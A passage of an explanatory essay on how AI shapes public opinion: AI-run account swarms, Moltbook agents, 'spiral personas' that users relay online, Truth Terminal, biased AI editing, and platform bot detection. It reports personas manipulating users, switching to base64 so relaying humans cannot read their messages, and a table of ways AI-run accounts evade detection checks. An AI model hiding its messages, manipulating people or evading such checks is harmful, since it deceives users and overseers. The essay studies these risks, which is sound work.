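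Their argument has some merit, because people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. But the study's purpose was to compare AI with people, and the deception did not produce a sound comparison. A less intrusive method was also available, as the moderators pointed out. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unwitting users.

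### A social network full of AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an example of a site where accounts cost almost nothing. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts from the site. They counted a post as political propaganda if it was about public affairs and deliberately used rhetorical techniques to promote an agenda. Only 1% of posts met this definition, but they made up 42% of all political posts.

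Of the 93,714 agents, 1,402 posted propaganda, and 50 of those produced 49% of it. Among comments on these posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda. Having many accounts did not guarantee attention, even from other agents, since about 69% of all posts on the site received no comments.

People also steered many of the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The security company Wiz, cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or about 88 per account.

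Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents typically check the site at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, and repeated prompting from its owner should disrupt that pattern. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li took a result under 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one over 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

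These percentages are rough because technical faults can make an agent's posts irregular, and someone can schedule human-written propaganda at regular intervals. Li's other clues, such as promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles, did not match the timing. But after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents back in, agents with irregular timing returned first, which gives the method some support. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, because Moltbook doesn't check.

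Whether a person or a model chose the words makes little difference to synthetic consensus. One person with 88 agents has enough accounts to outvote the residents in the toll thread. But nobody measured the opinions of people who read Moltbook, so it provides no evidence on whether such a crowd would persuade anyone.

### A cheaper crowd still needs an audience

AI clearly makes it easier to fake a convincing crowd. In 2016, people had to write the fake Americans' posts. A language model can now give thirty accounts different voices, answer replies at any hour and keep each account's story consistent. Persuasive chatbots are limited by the difficulty of getting people into a conversation, which these accounts might partly overcome by starting arguments with residents.

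Adapting its messages helps a swarm less if few people see them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough feedback might run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages. In the earlier calculation, however, finding one of the best of 100 goose memes took 1.2 million test views. A swarm whose posts get 50 views each would need 24,000 posts to collect that many. Its accounts could like one another's posts to move them higher in people's feeds, but this works only if the platform counts those likes. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount them.

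The ability to build trust slowly may be AI's more important advantage. After an account has spent a year discussing tomatoes in a neighbourhood group, its readers trust it when the toll comes up. Paying someone to do this for thirty accounts would be far too expensive for a campaign about a bridge, but an AI system could do it for little money. None of the three cases tested this advantage. The Zurich accounts operated for four months and rarely appeared twice in the same thread, and Moltbook's agents were not trying to win the trust of a human community.

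The toll's supporters can respond with AI-run accounts of their own. If they add thirty, visible support for scrapping the toll falls from 54% to 44% (70 of 160 accounts). That is still above the true 40%, because adding the same number of accounts to each side moves any uneven split closer to half and half, making the less popular side look more popular than it is.

Readers who learn about the fake accounts may stop trusting the thread. They would then ignore the 40 residents who really do want to scrap the toll, or accuse them of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. Eady and colleagues similarly say that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

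## Can AI influence the public without accounts of its own?

Yes, even if platforms removed every AI-run account, AI-written text would still reach the public through people who post it, tools that edit or explain posts, and private conversations with chatbots. Much less is known about how far these routes change opinions. The most striking figure, a shift almost nine times as large as the bias that caused it, comes from a simulation.

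### People who post for a chatbot

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes the strangest cases of human relay. Lopez had set out to investigate reports of people who became psychotic after long conversations with chatbots. She went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and avoided using AI in the search in case it sabotaged her work.

Psychosis turned out to be the exception. More often, a user had come to believe that a chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and interests, and had begun posting its writing. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because so many of them are preoccupied with spirals. She describes a typical case in stages, though the order and timing varied:

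1. In April 2025, someone using ChatGPT, usually with the model GPT-4o, reports that the AI has awakened.
2. In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a short preamble and a long AI-written manifesto about its consciousness. Soon the AI is writing most of the user's comments as well.
3. In June, the two begin a project. They may write "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which are files for restoring one particular persona. Some campaign for AI rights. Others publish manifestos, often so that future models will learn from them.
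4. By July, the person may have stopped writing altogether, and two personas may hold long exchanges through their users' accounts.

In one such exchange, the personas switched to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The people relaying the messages probably didn't know what they were posting. Accounts like theirs are hard to distinguish from AI-run ones, but they would pass a check for a human owner.

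Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. So a text that one user posts can change how another user's chatbot behaves. But she did not compare the seeds with ordinary mystical prompts, which might have worked just as well. A commenter on her post suggests an analogy with prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of. If the analogy holds, the seeds carry little information and only trigger behavior the model learned in training.

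The timing also suggests that the model mattered a great deal. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. The posting died down in August, when OpenAI retired the model. Users campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. Of the events Lopez describes, the restoration comes closest to a practical political success, though many people may have joined the campaign simply because they liked GPT-4o.

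Lopez considers three interpretations, which can overlap. The personas may be *friends* who really want company and want to exist beyond the end of a chat. They may be *parasites* that feed their users' false beliefs and spread as a result, by accident or on purpose. Or they may be *foes*, preparing for an AI takeover by gathering followers and planting ideas in training data. She thinks accidental parasitism is most likely, and that the personas mostly mean no harm. Her evidence can't settle the question, because a persona might write the same manifesto in all three cases.

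She also gives no counts, so her post doesn't show whether hundreds or tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 190 million a day by her figure, relayed personas. She looked in places where such people gather, so she would have missed anyone who awakened a persona and told nobody. She had few transcripts, so it is hard to tell whether the persona or the user first suggested posting. She names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users.

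There is also no evidence that the posts persuaded outsiders. General-interest forums shut them down quickly, which often led users to set up their own forums. The personas clearly influenced the people who talked to them, but their wider audience seems to have been mostly people who already had a persona or wanted one.

### What spreads, and why people spread it

Lopez treats the persona as the thing that acts. Raymond Douglas, who has tried to apply the biology of parasites to her cases, argues that selection acts instead on the pattern of text, which can exist in a prompt, a saved file or a person's habits. On his view, the persona is only a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. A persona could therefore be kind and sincere while the text that produces it spreads by getting its users to post all night, so the persona's kindness would be weak evidence that the pattern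 is harmless.

Douglas predicted that distinct strains should appear within about a year because different routes should favour different texts. Some strains would suit Reddit and others Discord, and some would be aimed at mystics and others at different audiences. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the personas. One reason to doubt the prediction is that AI companies retrain and withdraw models every few months, which may change the personas faster than selection among texts can.

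The blogger nostalgebraist had already raised a more basic objection in a comment on Lopez's post, comparing it to a description of Christianity in which people build large halls, gather in them to hear an unusual text and try to get others to read it, but which never mentions what the text claims or that Christians believe it. This would leave out the reason for the behaviour. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and in distress has an obvious motive for posting on its behalf. The belief may be mistaken, but nostalgebraist thinks misguided altruism explains the behaviour without any need for parasites.

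Lopez replied that a parasite can be harmful even if its host has good intentions, and that many users also act from a sense of self-importance that the AI planted and encouraged. Other commenters thought the self-importance often existed before the AI encouraged it.

Both sides can be partly right. Texts in which an AI claims to be conscious may well spread better than texts in which it doesn't, whether or not the claim is true. But they would do so only because people care about conscious beings, and we can't predict which text will spread using a theory that ignores people's reasons, which was also a problem for memetics. Researchers could give each volunteer one of two AI-written texts in the same style, with the AI claiming to be conscious and asking for help in only one of them, and count how many volunteers pass each text on.

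### Who approved Truth Terminal's posts?

Truth Terminal, an AI persona that has had an account on X since June 2024, is often cited as an AI that influenced people by itself. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, trained an open-weight Llama model partly on conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In another of Ayrey's projects, two Claude models talking to each other had invented a religion based on "Goatse", an obscene internet meme. Truth Terminal then posted on the same theme for months.

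In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen agreed to give Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October someone created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus and tagged the account, which began promoting it. The coin's total market value passed $150 million within days, and the share allotted to Truth Terminal was soon worth more than $1 million. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) records these events and Ayrey's denial that he created the coin.

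Ayrey approved the posts, at least at first. In July 2024 he said he was filtering them and that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". After the coin's rise, he told Agnew that he chose among the branches of text the model generated, picked out the salient parts and steered towards novelty. The introduction to the interview describes the system as having "limited autonomy" to post, which may mean that Ayrey had relaxed his control or may just overstate the system's independence. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again* calls Ayrey the AI's proxy, who consults it and then acts for it. None of these accounts establishes that the post promoting the coin went out without his approval.

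At least in July 2024, a person reviewed what Truth Terminal posted, so it was not an AI-run account as defined earlier. It was closer to the spiral personas, except that Ayrey selected what to post, while some of Lopez's users seem to have posted nearly everything the AI wrote. His selection may have helped make the account funny enough to attract a following.

The coin's price is weak evidence of persuasion. Traders could buy it because they expected other traders to buy it, without believing anything Truth Terminal wrote. But Ayrey said the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". A rule about AI accounts would not prevent that kind of influence, because it happens before anyone posts.

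### When AI edits what people say to each other

AI can also change people's own messages before they send them. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool to improve users' posts, which it has since discontinued. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such editing preserves the writer's opinion.

Researchers gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested subjects, such as gun control, feminism and atheism. The models had to improve or draft a post while preserving the original's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction on most subjects. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism whether the writer supported or opposed it, and less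 favourable to atheism.

Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so their biases would not cancel out if people used different tools. However, the scores come from software that compares a text with labelled examples, and a human reader might not notice the difference.

To estimate what such edits would do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence one another's opinions. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by mixing their initial view with the opinions they perceive around them:

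*xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × yⱼ(t)*

Here *xᵢ(0)* is person *i*'s initial opinion, and *λᵢ* is their stubbornness, the weight they keep giving to that opinion. *Wᵢⱼ* is the share of *i*'s attention given to person *j*, and these shares add up to 1. *yⱼ* is *j*'s opinion in the original version, and *j*'s opinion after the AI has edited it in the new one.

Suppose a city's residents start with an average support of 50 out of 100 for the bridge toll. Each gives a weight of 0.2 to their initial view and 0.8 to other people, and an editing tool makes every post sound 2 points more favourable to the toll. After one round, average support is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 52 = 51.6. Residents now express 51.6, the tool turns it into 53.6, and the next average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 53.6 = 52.9. The rise stops when the shift, *s*, reproduces itself:

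*s = 0.8 × (s + 2), so 0.2 × s = 1.6 and s = 8*

Support settles at 58, although the tool never moves any post by more than 2 points. Most of the shift from each round carries over to the next, and the tool adds to it.

The result agrees with Tsirtsis and colleagues' own formula only as a limiting case. They assume that the AI pulls each post some fraction of the way towards a fixed point, so its push weakens as people approach that point. If *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives editing, then:

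*final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m)) × initial tilt*

As *m* approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which gives the 8 points. If the tool instead moves every post a tenth of the way towards 70, the initial tilt is still 2 points on average, but *m* is 0.9 and the final shift is 5.7. Stubbornness matters even more:

| Weight on initial view (λ) | Final shift, constant 2-point tilt | Final shift, each post moved a tenth of the way towards 70 |
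|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.8 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

If people give their initial view at least half the weight, the network doesn't amplify the bias. Researchers have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model in experiments with people, but we can't tell from those tests how stubborn a city's residents would be about a toll.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that nobody has more total influence than anyone else and that the AI edits every post. If it edited only a tenth of them, the constant tilt would produce a shift of 0.8 points instead of 8. The residents in the example learn about the toll only from one another, but in reality news reports and the experience of paying it would also affect their views.

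Simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions. They used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users but simulated the users' opinions and reactions. The researchers varied how stubborn users were, let AI edit the posts of 60% of them, and applied the distortions they had measured in Gemma 3. On abortion, the average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the bias itself across the populations they tried. The shifts were largest when people were easily influenced and almost evenly divided.

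AI can affect how people read a post as well as how it is written. X has a button that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to have Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements from it. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4% opposed it.

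The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The difference depended mainly on a guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small, with 78 posts on one subject, and another AI model classified the statements. Still, the test shows that a platform can bias what its users read by changing one line of instructions, without using an AI-run account. A content rule would cover the explanations, but the platform would have to enforce it against its own product.

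### Private answers, and websites written for AI to read

A chatbot can influence someone who never sees a post. The experiments described earlier showed that a few minutes of conversation can move opinions by several points, and people who come with a question don't have to be persuaded to start talking. Suppose 25,000 of the toll city's 500,000 adults ask a chatbot about the toll, and its answers move them by an average of 4 points. Average opinion in the city then shifts by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points, and people monitoring social media see no sign of it.

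The chatbot's developer controls it, though, and other people, including the toll's opponent, can influence it only indirectly, through the text it processes. A developer may include a web page in the data that trains the next model, but this takes months and mixes the page with an enormous amount of other text. A chatbot may also find the page in a web search while answering, so the page can affect answers the same day.

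The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites get few human visitors, which is one reason researchers suspect their operators are writing for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the claim was true, which makes a false answer more likely than in ordinary use.

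Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites linked to the Kremlin, sometimes to debunk them. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. By this explanation, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because its search found almost nothing else, not necessarily because the network corrupted the model.

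The second explanation fits the evidence better, but it still leaves some cause for concern. Almost nobody writes about one city's bridge toll, so a few dozen pages against it might dominate a chatbot's search results. People's opinions also seem easiest to change on such little-discussed questions. Neither study measured whether readers believed the chatbots' answers.

Some of Lopez's users also published manifestos for future models to learn from. Ayrey recommended a benign version of this to Agnew, saying that people should flood future training data with varied and hopeful text because "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls". Nobody has shown that either effort changed a major model. Keeping AI off social platforms would not stop such efforts, since anyone can put up a website.

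### Could persuasion tools damage public reasoning by themselves?

All these routes could do harm without any AI wanting power. Daniel Kokotajlo made a general argument of this kind in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which he wrote in 2020, when chatbots were still poor at conversation. He labelled it speculation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Persuasion doesn't require AI that can do everything a person can, so AI tools for it may become powerful early.
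2. Political and religious movements will use the tools to recruit outsiders and to strengthen the loyalty of their own members.
3. Members will become harder to reach with opposing arguments, and the movements with the most money and data will have the best tools.
4. Society will get worse at recognising and solving its problems, including the dangers of AI.

Kokotajlo expected the decline to be gradual and defences to improve too. He thought the decline would still matter, because a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed, or software that helps a movement's memes spread 10% better, could change who wins. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

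The first step has held up well, since chatbots now persuade people in experiments. The petition experiments described earlier give some support to the second, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. The fourth step is the weakest. Kokotajlo based his claim that collective reasoning had worsened over the previous decade on his own impression, and conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

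One reply to Kokotajlo is that persuasion is not unique, since education also changes how people argue and which values win. On this view, how much persuasion matters depends on whether skill at it grows faster than the other skills that shape the future. He answered that education had not improved enough lately to make people noticeably more rational, whereas persuasion tools were improving quickly and would favour whoever controlled the technology platforms.

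Kokotajlo had predicted fewer and stronger ideologies. Other critics suggested that the number might stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave, and he conceded that he might have emphasised the wrong thing. When asked what defences he had in mind, he mentioned searchable records of conversations, Wikipedia and perhaps debate between AI systems, and hoped that people would invent more. Critics also argued that anyone promoting truly bizarre values would lose to rivals with more appealing ones. He agreed, but saw no reason to expect the most appealing ideas to be true or good.

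That last exchange seems to me central to the dispute, and it depends on how AI persuades. If AI works mainly by supplying accurate facts, better tools on every side could help the truth prevail. In the British experiments, facts often persuaded people, but the most persuasive chatbots also got more facts wrong.

### Ideas about AI that AI may help to spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit applies similar reasoning to successionism, the family of views that AI replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit considers these views false and dangerous, but he mainly asks why they might spread anyway.

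His answer starts with the discomfort people feel about AI. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could escape human control, but also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread catastrophe, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, or struggle to reconcile AI's dangers with a lifelong belief that technology improves life. An idea that relieves these tensions will be attractive whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves several at once, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and the future as good.

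Kulveit expects people to assemble the case for AI replacing humanity from ideas that are already popular. Contempt for human cruelty makes replacement seem less sad. Opposition to racism and to the mistreatment of animals can be extended into an argument that favouring humans is a prejudice. Describing AI systems as humanity's children makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world, and talk of unstoppable progress makes resistance look pointless.

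AI personas could then carry these ideas into private conversations. Kulveit argues that without moderation, people tend to give their time and money to personas that claim to be conscious and that form emotional bonds with them. Developers counteract this by training models to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He expects the result to be a softer message about partnership between humans and AI, and says its overall effect is unclear.

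One objection is that relief from discomfort could explain almost any belief, including the belief that successionism is dangerous. People may also hold successionism because they found an argument for it convincing, and an idea can be both comforting and true. Kulveit partly accepts this, noting that people can relieve the same discomfort by deciding that the risk is small, or that it's better for responsible people to build AI first. He thinks successionism is less common than these beliefs.

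He says the tension is strongest among people socially close to advanced AI development. If he is right, successionist views should be more common among them than among equally well-informed people elsewhere. Researchers could test this with a survey that also records how often each person talks with chatbots. But people who already favour AI may be more likely to work on it and to use it, so researchers would have to survey the same people over several years to find out whether their views came before their work or chatbot use.

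## Can platforms keep AI-run accounts out?

Platforms can remove many AI-run accounts and make the rest more expensive to run, but they can't keep all of them out. Detection software misses some of them and flags some people by mistake. A person can also pass a check for being human and then let an AI write everything. Reddit and X both introduced such checks in 2026, and Digg, a smaller rival of Reddit, closed its app after failing to control bots.

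### What each check establishes

| Check | What it can establish | How an AI-run account can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from one account, such as posting speed | The account behaves as software usually does | Post at a human pace from its owner's computer |
| Statistics on coordination | Several accounts are probably not acting independently | Vary what the accounts post, and where and when |
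| A puzzle (CAPTCHA) or a wave at the camera | Something passed a test that people usually pass | Use AI that can pass, or ask a person to do it |
| Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | Somebody unlocked a particular device | Have the operator unlock it |
| Iris scan or identity document | A particular person enrolled, perhaps only once | Borrow, buy or hijack that person's account |

Signals from individual accounts have become less useful for detecting AI as agents have moved onto people's own computers. OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, runs on the user's own machine. Mint's *Days after AI Spam warning, X rolls out automation detection measures* explains that OpenClaw's traffic comes from a legitimate internet address, so platforms struggle to tell the agent from its owner.

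Coordination statistics compare accounts' behaviour with what would be expected if they acted independently. Suppose a city's newspaper publishes 200 stories a month and two accounts each comment on ten of them. If both chose at random, they would have 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 stories in common on average, and the chance of sharing eight would be well under one in a billion. Two accounts that share eight are therefore almost certainly not choosing at random, but they may belong to neighbours who hate a bridge toll and comment on every story about it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns also come in bursts, and that operators could train a swarm of AI-run accounts to imitate the statistical patterns of those campaigns.

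A passkey check shows that somebody unlocked a device, but not who wrote a post. The user's phone or computer stores a secret key and gives the website a matching public one. At each check, the website sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the secret key. The website verifies the signature with the public key and never receives the fingerprint. One person could use the same phone to pass the check for thirty accounts, unless the platform limited the number of accounts per device.

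To stop one person from running many accounts, a platform needs to know that each account belongs to a different person. Sam Altman's World ID, for example, can scan people's irises to check that they have not registered before. This kind of proof of personhood would limit each person to one account, plus any they could persuade others to lend them. It would not stop people from posting AI-made memes themselves.

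### What errors do to a million accounts

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 5% are AI-run, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of people:

- *AI-run accounts flagged:* 50,000 × 0.90 = 45,000
- *AI-run accounts missed:* 50,000 − 45,000 = 5,000
- *people flagged:* 950,000 × 0.02 = 19,000

The detector correctly classifies 98% of human-run accounts, yet 30% of the accounts it flags (19,000 of 64,000) are run by people. That share rises as AI-run accounts become rarer. If they made up 1% of all accounts, the same detector would flag 9,000 AI-run accounts and 19,800 human-run ones.

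Platforms can reduce the harm by asking flagged accounts to pass a check instead of removing them immediately. Suppose 95% of flagged people pass and the rest fail or give up, while 20% of flagged AI-run accounts pass because their operators do the check for them.

| What the platform does | AI-run accounts still active | People who lose their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Removes every flagged account | 5,000 | 19,000 |
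| Removes flagged accounts that fail a check | 14,000 | 950 |

With these invented pass rates, the check saves the accounts of about 18,000 people but lets 9,000 AI-run accounts back in. A platform that cares most about keeping its users will choose the check, but one facing a swarm of AI-run accounts just before an election might not.

Real users get annoyed when platforms mistake them for automated accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints in May from people whom X had stopped from posting or replying because their activity looked automated. One said that X's spam criteria had "run AMOK". Complaints like these show that such errors happen but don't establish how often.

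### What Reddit, Digg and X have tried

Platforms have long had written rules against deceptive bots, but they used to enforce them loosely. In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame tried to publish a harmless test post from an automated account on eight platforms and succeeded on all of them: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X. Meta's three platforms suspended them several times first, and TikTok's CAPTCHAs slowed them down, but Reddit, Mastodon and X offered almost no resistance. A single harmless post is an easy test, and a platform might still catch an account that kept posting.

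Digg reopened to the public in January 2026 as a site where users vote on links and posts. Two months later it laid off much of its staff and withdrew its app. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had arrived within hours of the launch. According to ABC Money's *Digg Layoffs Crush Staff As Bot Spam Kills Reboot* (2026), the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own tools and hired outside firms, but these measures failed. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *A Year After Announcing Comeback, Digg Cuts Jobs*, Mezzell said that a community platform loses its foundation when nobody can trust its votes and comments.

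Bots may not have been the whole reason. Daily Dot's *'RIP Digg, again'* notes that Mezzell also blamed the pull of established platforms, and Digg's post on X said only that it had not found the right "product-market fit". A struggling company may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest. Still, Digg is a warning for any new site that ranks content by votes, because fake accounts there can move posts up or down as well as comment.

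A few weeks after Digg closed, Reddit announced an "App" label for the profiles of automated accounts that follow the rules, and a human-verification check for accounts that seem automated but have no label. Jacobs's *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* lists unusually rapid posting among the triggers for a check, and passkeys, Face ID and World ID among the accepted tools. Reddit may require government documents where the law demands them, as in the UK and Australia, though it says it doesn't prefer this method. It may restrict accounts that fail the check.

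Reddit's policy restricts automated accounts unless they are open about being automated. People may still post text that an AI wrote for them, and each community can set its own standard, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

In July Reddit said that new systems based on language models were preventing an average of 23 million spam views a day (PCWPlus, *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen*, 2026). One of its targets was covert marketing. Brands had been planting posts on Reddit, hoping ChatGPT or Gemini would repeat them, since chatbots often cite the site (Deccan Chronicle, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026). A political campaign could do the same, so removing fake accounts from Reddit may also protect people who never visit it.

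In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X would probably suspend any account where no human was tapping the screen, "even if you're just experimenting". He told developers with urgent needs to use X's official interface for software. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) covers 24 hours in July when X posted live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies, and one spammer changed methods 40 times.

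In October X added a "liveness check" for accounts that its systems flag for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to an announcement quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The user must send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X also plans to accept a wave at the camera. In *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, Hutchinson (2026) mentions reports that X's bot problem has grown under Elon Musk, who promised to defeat the spam bots, and says X may have made the problem worse by launching its own chatbot accounts for businesses.

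It is hard to judge from the companies' reports whether any of this works. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that number would rise if detection improved or if more bots arrived. It also includes accounts removed for any kind of spam, whether or not AI wrote it. The 23 million prevented views are a better guide to exposure, but they are Reddit's own estimate of what would otherwise have happened. None of these figures shows how many AI-run accounts the systems missed or how many people they wrongly flagged.

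In the University of Zurich's covert experiment, Reddit identified most of the AI-run accounts, while the forum's users apparently suspected none. This small outside check suggests that software may be much better than readers at spotting such accounts, though the Zurich accounts kept posting for four months.

A platform could estimate how many AI-run accounts it misses by hiring outsiders to operate a few hundred harmless ones without telling its detection team, then counting how many are still active after three months. To estimate how many human-run accounts it wrongly flags, it could have staff investigate a random sample of flagged accounts by hand.

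### Will users accept strict checks?

In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander expected platforms to take measures like these. On Astral Codex Ten, he seriously considered the possibility that half of a person's online friends could be propaganda bots that post good material for months and occasionally slip in a political message. He thought this would happen rarely or not at all, partly because platforms would stop it.

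He listed several ways platforms might keep AI-run accounts out. CAPTCHAs could work for a while, since an AI able to solve them might be too expensive to use on thousands of accounts. Google or Facebook could vouch for people with years of normal-looking messages. As a last resort, sites could charge a fee per account that a person could afford but the owner of thousands of bots could not. His argument did not depend on any one of these working. He reasoned that if bots became so bad that people were better off logging off, platforms would have strong reasons to take "draconian" measures, and users to accept them. Since such measures seemed possible in principle, he thought platforms would probably adopt them.

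Events have partly supported his view. X now asks some users for a video of their face, and Reddit, whose users value their anonymity, accepts a tool built on biometrics. But these checks apply only to suspected accounts, and Ratnam (2026), in *Reddit new rule*, reports that Reddit expects most users never to face one. So nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would tolerate a check on everyone.

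Digg is harder to reconcile with Alexander's prediction. It had strong reasons to keep bots out, but it failed within two months. Perhaps only large companies can afford good enough defences. His prediction could then hold for Reddit and X, while AI bots make it harder for anyone to start a competitor.

A more serious problem is that Alexander's argument relies on users noticing the bots. People complain about crude spam and may leave over it, so platforms lose money if they ignore it. But an AI-run "night nurse" who answers questions about tomatoes and only occasionally mentions the toll is pleasant company, and the platform counts the account as an active user. Schroeder and colleagues point out that users often can't tell sophisticated bots from people, so they can't punish a platform by leaving. The researchers agree that platforms would act if many users left, but expect them to remove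 only enough bots to keep engagement high. The pressure Alexander describes should therefore work well against spam but poorly against accounts like the nurse's, which worried him most.

He was also optimistic because he expected most bots to promote cryptocurrency scams, since people rarely change their minds on big political questions. X's statement in July that nearly all of its spam is about money fits this prediction. But the statement covers only the spam that X recognised, and an account that sells nothing is harder to recognise. He also expected fear of a backlash to discourage bots, and wrote that he would never buy another can of Pepsi if he learned that a friend he had known for a year was a chatbot run by the company. That fear should deter a company with a brand to protect, but it won't deter an operator whom nobody can identify.

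Alexander also predicted that in 2030, when his readers are asked what share of the accounts they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots, their median answer will be 5% or less. He gave this an 85% chance. Because the survey measures what readers believe, the answer will be low if the bots are convincing enough, however many there are.

### Who bears the cost

What worried Alexander more than bots was that companies and governments might use them as an excuse to take away people's privacy. Schroeder and colleagues, who support stronger proof of identity, name several costs of their own:

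- Millions of people online have no identity documents, so a strict rule would exclude them along with the bots.
- Biometric checks create privacy risks.
- Criminals can hijack a verified account, and readers may then trust it more than they would an unverified one.
- Dissidents, activists and whistleblowers may be in danger if they have to give their real names.

To keep users anonymous, Reddit splits the information between itself and an outside company. The company checks that a person exists but does not learn her Reddit username, while Reddit learns that the username has passed but not who she is. This protects a dissident unless somebody obtains both sets of records and can match them. Reddit also says it favours methods that don't keep identity data for long, which would leave less data to obtain. Schroeder and colleagues similarly propose accounts that are verified but anonymous,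 with periodic checks to catch hijackers.

The blogger Philosophy Bear, to whom Alexander was replying, had warned that fees to keep bots out would make the internet less democratic. A lobbying firm can easily pay a few dollars a month, but a student or a pensioner may not be able to.

Platforms may also be reluctant to search thoroughly for AI-run accounts, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, and suggest compulsory monitoring with public audits. They recognise that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes, so they propose commercial pressure as a compromise, such as excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. This would avoid some political interference, but it would give a few large companies, including Apple and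 Google, more power over other platforms.

### Making a false majority expensive

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms of AI-run accounts more complicated and expensive to run, more likely to be discovered, and more damaging to their operators if discovered. They don't aim to exclude every such account, because detectors and evaders keep adapting to each other.

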